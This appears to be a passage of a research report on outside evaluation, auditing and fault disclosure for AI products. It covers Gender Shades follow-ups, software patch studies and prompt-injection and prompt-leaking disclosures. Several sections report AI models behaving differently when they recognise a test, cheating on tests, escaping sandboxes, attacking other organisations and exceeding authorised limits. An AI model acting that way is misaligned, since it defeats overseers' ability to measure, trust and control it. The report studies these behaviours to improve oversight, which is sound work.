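Repeating a test properly can be expensive. The twelve runs in the table cost about $358,500 in total, and a tester who could afford only one might have got a score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. The score can also change if the developer updates the model or its filters, or if the tester allows more attempts or, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, counts cheating differently.

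### Models that recognise a test

Even a tester who copies every setting can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently in what appears to be a test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement with the report concerned this problem. METR had also noticed some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its confidence depended partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

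The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves 5% of the time in real use but only 0.5% of the time in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.4%, which is less than a third of the true rate.

Testers can partly correct for this by reading the raw chain of thought and setting aside the runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. In this example, the remaining runs would show the true 5%. The correction fails if the model recognises a test without writing that it has.

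METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had evidently not trained the model to hide its intentions and was able to catch the cheating. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Mythos 5.2's lower rate of sandbox escapes is hard to interpret for the same reason.

METR argues that testing a finished model is not enough and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument, citing the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a model's development. An evaluator given only the final version before release would have been too late to prevent it. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, adds that much of the risk depends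 on the developer's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

### What an evaluator needs for a counterexample

An outsider who wants to disprove a claim needs to know exactly what the developer claimed and how it tested the claim.

| Published detail | What an outsider can do with it | Omission that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| A claim with a number and a scope | Look for a use or group for which the number is wrong | Words such as "robust" with no measure attached |
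| Model version and active safeguards | Test the same system | A setting or version that only the company can use |
| Harness, prompts, effort and budget | Repeat the test, or show that a small change reverses the result | A reference to an internal testing framework |
| Scoring rule and individual answers | Score the answers again under another rule | A single overall score |
| Transcripts | Look for cheating, grading errors and signs that the model recognised the test | A summary of the model's behavior |
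| Number of tasks | Judge whether a gap could be due to chance | A percentage alone |

The number of tasks is easy to publish and is essential for comparing a developer's score with an outsider's. Suppose a developer reports a score of 60% and an outsider gets 50%. If each ran 100 independent tasks, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of almost 14 points, so the outsider's result would not refute the developer's. With 1,000 tasks each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, and the developer would need to explain the 10-point difference.

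ARC Prize's work on two earlier models is a good example of disclosure. Its staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both models scored below 1%. ARC Prize also released its analysis package and links to replays of the public games, so readers can see where the models went wrong in individual games.

Dangerous-capability tests are harder to publish in full, because a transcript might contain instructions for a weapon. A short statement about what is missing would still help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they know that someone outside the companies has judged whether the omissions matter.

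### The case for auditors with privileged access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to turn such arrangements into a profession. They argue that publication alone can't give the public well-founded trust, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and most readers would need an expert to interpret them. An auditor would see the confidential material, as companies' financial auditors already do, check the developer's safety claims against it and publish a conclusion.

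The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, where an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones, but concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

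METR's review of the staff survey would probably count as level 1, since METR saw Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations and had to trust them. A level 2 auditor might have interviewed the five employees.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. This would matter for a company like Anthropic, which sometimes releases several models within weeks of each other.

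A common objection is that auditors could become too friendly with the companies they check. A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The proposal's safeguards are standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that supervises the auditors. METR takes no payment from companies but still depends on them for access, and a company that disliked one report could refuse to cooperate on the next. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing.

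Cost and capacity are harder to solve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss problems in areas they never reach, though he would still rather have them there than not.

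Secrets could also leak from auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an auditor with access to several companies' unreleased models would be a more tempting target.

### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

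Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six members, who work separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

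METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle get more information and can publish without approval.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks closer to contract work than to an audit.

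Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees whom OpenAI has authorised | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
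| Limits on publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

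OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord, but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. That criticism seems fair, given that Transluce itself rejects the comparison between its access and an employee's.

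Apollo will test specific claims, so even limited access could produce strong counterexamples. One claim is that OpenAI's models have not covertly tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would disprove. Apollo will also assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert controls, which is harder to establish from individual cases.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but they couldn't tell whether it was damning.

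Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company. The public version will leave out models used only inside OpenAI, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

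## AI products before and after outsiders reported their faults

To learn whether reporting a fault gets it fixed, researchers have to test a product before and after the report, ideally alongside similar products that nobody had reported on. Very few have done this. The best-measured case predates ChatGPT by several years and involves programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

### Three face-analysis products, tested twice

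In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii for a study called Gender Shades. They used 1,270 photographs of politicians from three African and three Nordic countries, which gave them a fairly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table shows each company's error gap, the difference between its highest and lowest error rates across groups.

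| Company | Days until new version | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.4% | 16.7% | −17.7 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Megvii | 190 | 33.7% | 3.6% | −30.1 |

The companies didn't have to sacrifice accuracy for other people to achieve this. Their overall error rates fell too, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

IBM released its new version first but still had by far the largest gap. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, so its lower figure would mislead a customer whose app used every answer.

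The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not tested. Amazon's program was wrong on 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's on 22.5%, and neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

### Whether the study caused the improvement

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the study influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested those two in 2017. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women may have been 31% all along, or it may have fallen from 50% that year, an improvement of almost 19 points and about as much as some of the named companies achieved. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

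The companies also weren't chosen at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked their three partly for their market share. The follow-up added Amazon because police were using its technology, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly discussed the original study. So Kairos had already heard about the problem, even though the original study hadn't named the company.

Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group that got the most publicity. The study could have caused this pattern, but any general improvement would have produced a similar one, because the programs had made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men to begin with.

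The timing doesn't separate the effect of publication from that of private notice. On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a copy of the paper that named none of them, and told them when it would become public. *The New York Times* covered the results on 9 February 2018 and named the companies. If the 66 days in the table run from the private notice, as the dates suggest, IBM released its new version on 23 February, two weeks after the article. IBM probably started work before the article appeared, but it also knew that publication was coming, so its speed doesn't show that a private email with no deadline would have worked as well.

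Microsoft and Megvii released theirs one day apart, more than four months after the article. By then, both companies had received the notice and the publicity. To measure the effect of each separately, researchers would have to tell some companies about a fault without planning to publish it, which would leave the public uninformed about faulty products.

The measurement has weaknesses. Both tests used the same photographs. The companies hadn't received the collection, but they could have rebuilt it from the information in the original paper and tuned their programs to it. Both tests also left out photographs in which a program found no face, so a company could have lowered its error rate by making its program reject difficult pictures, although there's no evidence that any of them did.

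### Later tests

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) used new photographs in *Saving Face*, which reduces the worry that companies had tuned their programs to the earlier ones. In October 2019 they tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. By then Amazon's gender guesses had also been tested publicly, in the follow-up study of January 2019, but Clarifai's had not.

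| Company | Publicly tested on gender before? | Gap between groups, guessing gender | Gap between groups, guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Programs from the companies that outsiders had tested did far better at guessing gender, even on unfamiliar photographs. But they still guessed the ages of darker-skinned women much less accurately than those of lighter-skinned people. Raji and colleagues suggest that public tests may give companies a reason to improve only on the task that outsiders measured.

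Clarifai had a smaller gap on age, but it guessed age correctly for only 55% of the pictures overall, compared with 74% for Microsoft. A program that does badly for everyone has less room for a gap, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Clarifai's program was better. As with Amazon in 2018, nobody had measured Clarifai's gap on gender earlier, so that gap may already have been shrinking.

Amazon may be a second case in which public naming led to a fix, but the timing leaves this uncertain. Its program was wrong on 31% of darker-skinned women and had almost no gap 14 months later. According to Biometric Update, Amazon replied to the January 2019 study that it had released a new version in November 2018, before the study named it. If that version fixed the fault, publicity about Amazon in particular can't have been the cause, although Amazon could have read the publicity about its competitors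 for most of 2018. Amazon also disputed the findings. VentureBeat reported its complaint that the researchers hadn't stated their confidence threshold, and its claim that internal tests of the updated version showed no difference in accuracy across ethnicities.

In 2021, results on the original photographs were still much better than in 2017. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) found that Microsoft's program correctly classified 95.9% of darker-skinned women and Amazon's 96.7%. Qiu and colleagues warn that the companies may have trained their programs on these photographs by then.

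Their results on a separate collection of mugshots help to test that suspicion. Microsoft's error rate for African-American women was 3.7%, close to its 4.1% for darker-skinned women in the original photographs, so its improvement seems to have carried over. Amazon's was 7.1%, about twice its 3.3% on the original photographs. This would fit Amazon having tuned its program to the public test, but the mugshots may also have been harder for the program. Both programs still made far fewer errors on white men, at 0.2% and 0.5%.

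Improvements can also fade. Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, returned to the celebrity photographs and found that accuracy on some tasks had dropped since the earlier test and that bias in guessing age had increased. A single follow-up a few months after publication would miss this kind of reversal.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly criticizes AI audits in general because researchers who follow up at all usually just repeat a one-time test later. It presents a system that repeatedly tests how models from OpenAI and DeepSeek treat social issues. Monthly tests of this kind in 2018 could have shown when Microsoft's error rate fell. A drop in January, before the newspaper article, would have made private notice the more likely cause, but the only two measurements were 15 months apart, too far apart to date the change.

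### The case for naming several competitors

Raji and Buolamwini argue that researchers should test several companies at once and name them. If a study keeps the names secret, customers and journalists don't know whom to press for a fix. If it names only one company, that company can claim that the whole industry has the same problem. If it names several, the study gets more press attention, and each company has to worry that a rival will fix the fault first and advertise the fix.

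The evidence fits this argument but does not prove it. Microsoft and Megvii may have released their new versions a day apart because they were watching each other, or by coincidence. No one tested companies that a study had kept anonymous, or a company that was the only one a study named.

*AI auditing* (2024) looked at a wider range of audits and found that academic audits that publicly call out their targets and are picked up by journalists, activists or regulators tend to bring about the most observable changes. A company that responds to a newspaper usually issues a statement, but one that quietly fixes a fault after a private email may leave no trace. Researchers who count observable changes will therefore underestimate what private reports achieve.

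Some of those changes were withdrawals. After an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train image models, its creators took it offline. Microsoft discontinued a collection of celebrity faces after a *Financial Times* investigation. In 2020, IBM left the face analysis market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling their face analysis products to American police, at least for a time. These decisions followed large protests over racial justice, so Gender Shades was at most one of several causes. They went further than reducing error rates would have, because an accurate program can still help police track people.

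### Private reports about language models

Security researchers who find a weakness in a language model usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer before they publish. Their papers often record which companies responded, and this gives some evidence of what companies do before publication.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a weakness that affected many language model services. Researchers reported it to 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, and Mistral AI fixed it in September. Microsoft judged the severity to be moderate and fixed it in October for the models it hosts. Other providers declined to act, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. The researchers published their findings in November.

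All four named fixes came before publication, so publicity about the weakness can't have caused them directly. But the companies presumably expected the researchers to publish, and that expectation may have sped up the fixes. The four are also only a seventh of the providers that received the report. The researchers don't say how many of the others declined to act or didn't reply, and their paper doesn't cover the period after publication, when publicity could have affected those companies. A second check in 2026 would have been the most informative part of the study.

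The providers that declined may have acted reasonably. A fix can slow a service or raise its cost, and companies can disagree about whether the risk justifies that. But customers couldn't weigh the risk themselves until November, and attackers could exploit the weakness in the meantime.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a case in which a second report to providers worked better than the first. A researcher named Green disclosed the underlying weakness in May 2026 and said the providers had not acknowledged any security implications. Another team later sent them full technical details and preliminary results from a search of public datasets, which had found exposed secrets. All the providers acknowledged that report, and the team could no longer carry out the attacks.

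The evidence of actual harm may have persuaded the providers, since a company can dismiss a theoretical weakness more easily than a list of leaked secrets. But the two reports also came from different senders, and the providers may have been working on a fix since May.

The response to a report also depends on who receives it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that many apps could reveal their hidden instructions to users. The researchers contacted 368 app developers directly, as well as the platforms that host the apps. Some developers acted, for example by removing personal information from the instructions. After the warning, the developer of a popular travel app cancelled an access key it had left in the instructions. The platforms had acknowledged the reports but had not yet told the researchers what they would do.

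An app developer can cancel a key in minutes, but a platform may have to redesign how it separates instructions from users. The developers' repairs limited the damage from a leak but did not prevent leaks. A count of fixes should therefore separate repairs to individual products from repairs to the underlying cause.

### Which faults companies agree to hear about

A private report can work only if the company has a way to receive it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, while 40% ran bug bounties. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI in their policies.

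Companies that did mention AI were much more willing to accept reports of some faults than others. The table shows how many policies accept or exclude each kind.

| Fault | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by extracting information from it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
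| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of faults that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. They more often exclude false statements and jailbreaks, although a model card largely covers what a model gets wrong and what it refuses to do. Someone who found that a model refused far fewer harmful requests than its developer claimed in the card might have no official way to report it. Piao and colleagues also found that most public AI incidents concern content safety, while companies' policies focus on technical vulnerabilities.

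The companies give reasons for these exclusions. Google points out that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. Meta excludes problems that outsiders can't reproduce consistently. These objections are fair when a report describes one bad answer, but weaker when it shows that a model fails on 30% of a well-chosen set of prompts, because the company can rerun the prompts and measure whether a new version does better.

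Pay is less clearly an obstacle. Of the 33 bounty programs that publish rewards for AI faults, 20 pay the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine pay more than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four pay less. Policies are also improving. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and 2025, most of them since 2023. In one of the earliest, in December 2018, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

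None of this shows how many reports led to a fix. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, so outsiders can't calculate what proportion of faults developers repaired or how long the repairs took. Public contests such as Gray Swan's and AI Village's reveal somewhat more, but their results don't show whether later models resist the same attacks. For ordinary software, researchers have much better records of when companies released patches.

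### Safe harbour and shared reporting

Outside testers also run a legal risk. Many AI companies forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection in their terms of service. Someone who sends a model thousands of prompts to measure a failure rate can look like an attacker, and the company might close the person's account or sue. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers for a "safe harbour", in which a company would promise not to take legal action against people who tested its system in good faith and followed its rules.

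Piao and colleagues found such protection in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. But that 67% is only about 32 of the 264 companies, and a promise about security testing may not protect someone who studies racial bias.

The 2025 proposal also includes a standard form for reporting flaws, with fields for the system and version, the policy that the behavior violates, and instructions for reproducing it. If the fault concerns a model's answers, the tester should say how often the bad answer appears across relevant prompts. This would let companies separate systematic flaws from isolated mistakes, which the reviewers at DEF CON had to do by hand.

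The researchers want a central body to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Longpre and Appel explain that a flaw in one company's model is often present in another's. A tester who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and that company has little reason to warn its rivals. The body would set a period of secrecy for dangerous flaws, then make them public.

Such a body could also replace two unreliable ways of reporting flaws. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says that people now either email a developer privately and hear nothing more, or shame the company on social media, and that neither ensures a fix. Gender Shades gave the companies private notice and a fixed publication date, which combined elements of both. That may be why it worked better than a typical email or post, although we can't tell from the study which element mattered.

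Longpre and colleagues have since built a reporting system called FLARE-AI. They first compared 12 existing systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Short forms are easier to complete. But most of the systems collect little more than a model's name, even though the same model can behave differently in an app, through a programming interface or inside another company's product.

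FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. People reporting faults that involve such material get directions to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else has to fill in only six fields and can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. This would have suited the researchers who contacted 28 providers about Whisper Leak.

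Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked security researchers to use a prototype to report real flaws. These sessions helped them remove confusing terms from the form. They haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the site as a demo. The design also increases the risk of leaks, since a report may go to a dozen organisations before anyone has fixed the fault.

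### Incidents, internal tests and publicity in 2026

OpenAI recently made two decisions, one after the attack on Hugging Face and the other after internal tests. These decisions help to separate the effects of an incident, private knowledge and publication.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. On 7 August it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

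Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Any company that discovered its software attacking another business would want to stop it, even if nobody else knew. That is enough to explain why OpenAI contained its agents. Hugging Face's disclosure came first and may have helped OpenAI discover the attack, but the order of events alone doesn't prove that it did.

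The longer pauses, which lost OpenAI time in a competitive market, are harder to explain. By August the company was facing public criticism and an investigation by California's attorney general. It had also just learned that its supposedly isolated test environment wasn't isolated, which would have been a good reason to stop even if the public hadn't known. Anthropic's pauses also followed both an incident and publicity, so it is unclear from either case what the incident or the publicity would have done alone.

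The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to showing the effect of a developer's private knowledge of a fault. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The public learned about the decision and the weakness together, so publishing the weakness can't have caused the decision.

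Still, OpenAI made that decision after spending the summer explaining why its agents had exceeded their limits, and after another agent had got past a network filter during training on 20 September. If a new public model had then done something similar, the company could hardly have claimed to be surprised. It would also have had to publish a report on the model under SB 53. The earlier publicity may therefore have made OpenAI take the test results more seriously.

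OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it cheated unusually often in METR's tests, which gives this explanation some support. But cheating on a coding task is less alarming than leaving an authorised environment, and Sol was a weaker model, so the two decisions aren't a controlled comparison. Outsiders also hear about cancelled releases only when the company or its staff reveal them, and they can't count the models that companies released despite similar private results.

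It remains unclear how much these responses reduced the risk. Pausing a training run prevents accidents during the pause, and shelving a model keeps it away from the public. To show that a fault has become rarer, a developer has to run the same test on the old and new models.

### From one card to the next

Developers' own cards contain some before-and-after comparisons. If publication leads developers to make their products more robust, the weaknesses a developer admits in one card should shrink more by the next card than those it kept to itself. No published study appears to have tested this.

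Single examples can support either conclusion. Claude Haiku 5.5 resists prompt injection far better than Haiku 4.5 did, but Mythos 5 resisted it less well than its predecessors, and Opus 5.5 was worse than earlier models at refusing malicious coding requests. Anthropic had already published results on both subjects.

Some apparent successes of publication can't be due to it. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic seems to have introduced that test with the newer model and published both results together, so readers learned how serious the weakness had been only after the company had reduced it.

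Chance would also make admitted weaknesses appear to improve. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and discusses the two worst results in its card. Those two results probably reflect some bad luck, so they would tend to improve on a retest even if the model hadn't changed. A fair study would need a comparison group of equally bad results that the developer never published. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to assemble one because it can see internal test results, but Anthropic would have to agree to keep running the same tests.

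A before-and-after comparison would be simpler for OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material, because its card already gives separate detection rates for different racial groups. The rate is by far the lowest for images tagged as Black. If OpenAI tests the next version on the same images, anyone will be able to see whether the gap has narrowed. OpenAI could also test both versions on new images, to check that any improvement isn't limited to the images it already knew about.

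## What software patches and food labels show about disclosure

Researchers have much better records to study in software security and food labelling than in AI. Public databases list many thousands of software vulnerabilities, often with the dates when each became public and when the software's maker released a patch. Researchers can therefore compare many repairs, whereas Gender Shades followed three companies. Packaged foods carry printed nutrition figures, so researchers can check whether a recipe changed after a new label appeared.

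### Do vendors patch sooner once a vulnerability is public?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined vulnerability records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports to vendors and publishes warnings. Some vulnerabilities became public before a patch existed, and others stayed private until one did.

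The researchers estimated that publication made vendors that hadn't yet released a patch 137% more likely to do so on any given day, or 2.37 times as likely as before. Immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), the journal version, reports nearly the same result, with the chance rising "by nearly two and a half times", and consistent results from a second set of data.

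The two 2006 figures are consistent if a vendor's chance of releasing a patch is the same each day. A vendor with a 2% daily chance takes 50 days on average. Multiplying that chance by 2.37 cuts the average by 29 days, to 21.

Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors in general took longer to patch vulnerabilities that CERT/CC didn't handle, perhaps because the centre had good contacts at the vendors and analysed each problem for them. How quickly vendors respond to a report may therefore depend on who sends it and how well they explain the problem, as well as on whether the public can read it.

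Comparing average patch times can wrongly suggest that vendors patch public vulnerabilities more slowly than private ones. In this invented example, vendors patch public vulnerabilities faster whether they are severe or minor, but finders mostly report the severe ones privately.

| | Reported privately | Average days to patch | Made public | Average days to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
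| Minor | 20 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| All | 100 | 36 | 100 | 51 |

Overall, the public vulnerabilities seem to take 15 days longer, because most of them are minor ones that vendors leave for later.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released, and also found that public vulnerabilities stayed unpatched longer than private ones. It suggested the same explanation as in the table. But after fitting a model that accounts for severity, year and type of vendor, it concluded that patches for privately reported vulnerabilities took about 35% longer, or 63% in an updated version.

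The blog appears to have interpreted this result backwards. In the kind of model it used, a positive coefficient means that patches came sooner. The other coefficients make sense only if read that way, with faster patches for severe vulnerabilities and open-source software. The average effect of private reporting is also positive, so unless that variable is coded the other way round, vendors were about 35% *more* likely to patch a privately reported vulnerability on any given day.

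The average also combines years with different estimates. For a vulnerability of average severity, the published coefficients imply that private reporting multiplied the daily chance of a patch by 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. The blog describes its model's quality as very poor, so these figures deserve little weight. But the reanalysis doesn't confirm that publication speeds up patches, and the evidence for that still comes mainly from Arora and colleagues' own models.

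Those models can't remove every difference between the two groups either, because nobody chose at random which vulnerabilities to publish. For example, a finder might publish immediately only when a problem is easy to understand, and such a problem may also be easy to fix.

Other companies can also affect how fast a vendor responds. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied vulnerabilities that several vendors shared and found that patch times depended both on competitors with the same vulnerability and on affected vendors in other markets. This makes it more plausible that Microsoft and Megvii watched each other after Gender Shades, though the study was about software patches, not face analysis.

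### Attacks after publication

Publishing a software vulnerability can speed up repairs and still leave users worse off, because attackers learn about it too. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, an early working paper by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), found that vendors responded quickly to immediate publication, but attacks became more frequent before declining over time.

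In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured attacks using honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate use, so traffic reaching them is suspect. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They then compared the traffic with known attack patterns for 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities and found attacks on only 44 of them.

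The table shows two estimates of the change in the number of attacks per computer per day. The first compares how much attacks changed from one period to the next in different groups of vulnerabilities. The second also accounts for lasting differences between individual vulnerabilities and between the honeypots' locations.

| Event | Change, first method | Change, second method |
|---|---|---|
| A secret vulnerability becomes public without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
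| The vendor patches a public vulnerability | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| A secret vulnerability becomes public along with its patch | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods show more attacks after publication, but they give different results on whether patching a known vulnerability reduces attacks. A third method, which also accounts for how much time has passed, shows a reduction. Even the average increase of 0.74 is shaky, because it comes entirely from the first three of eight comparisons between periods. The other five average slightly below zero.

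The honeypots did show that a patch can help attackers. Among vulnerabilities that attracted attacks, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if the vulnerability was published with a patch, and 40 days if it was published without one. Arora and colleagues think attackers learn from the patch because it shows which code the vendor changed.

A much larger study of real companies, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared vulnerabilities that finders had announced to everyone with others they had first disclosed only to a limited group. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to Mitra and Ransbotham's summary for LSE Business Review.

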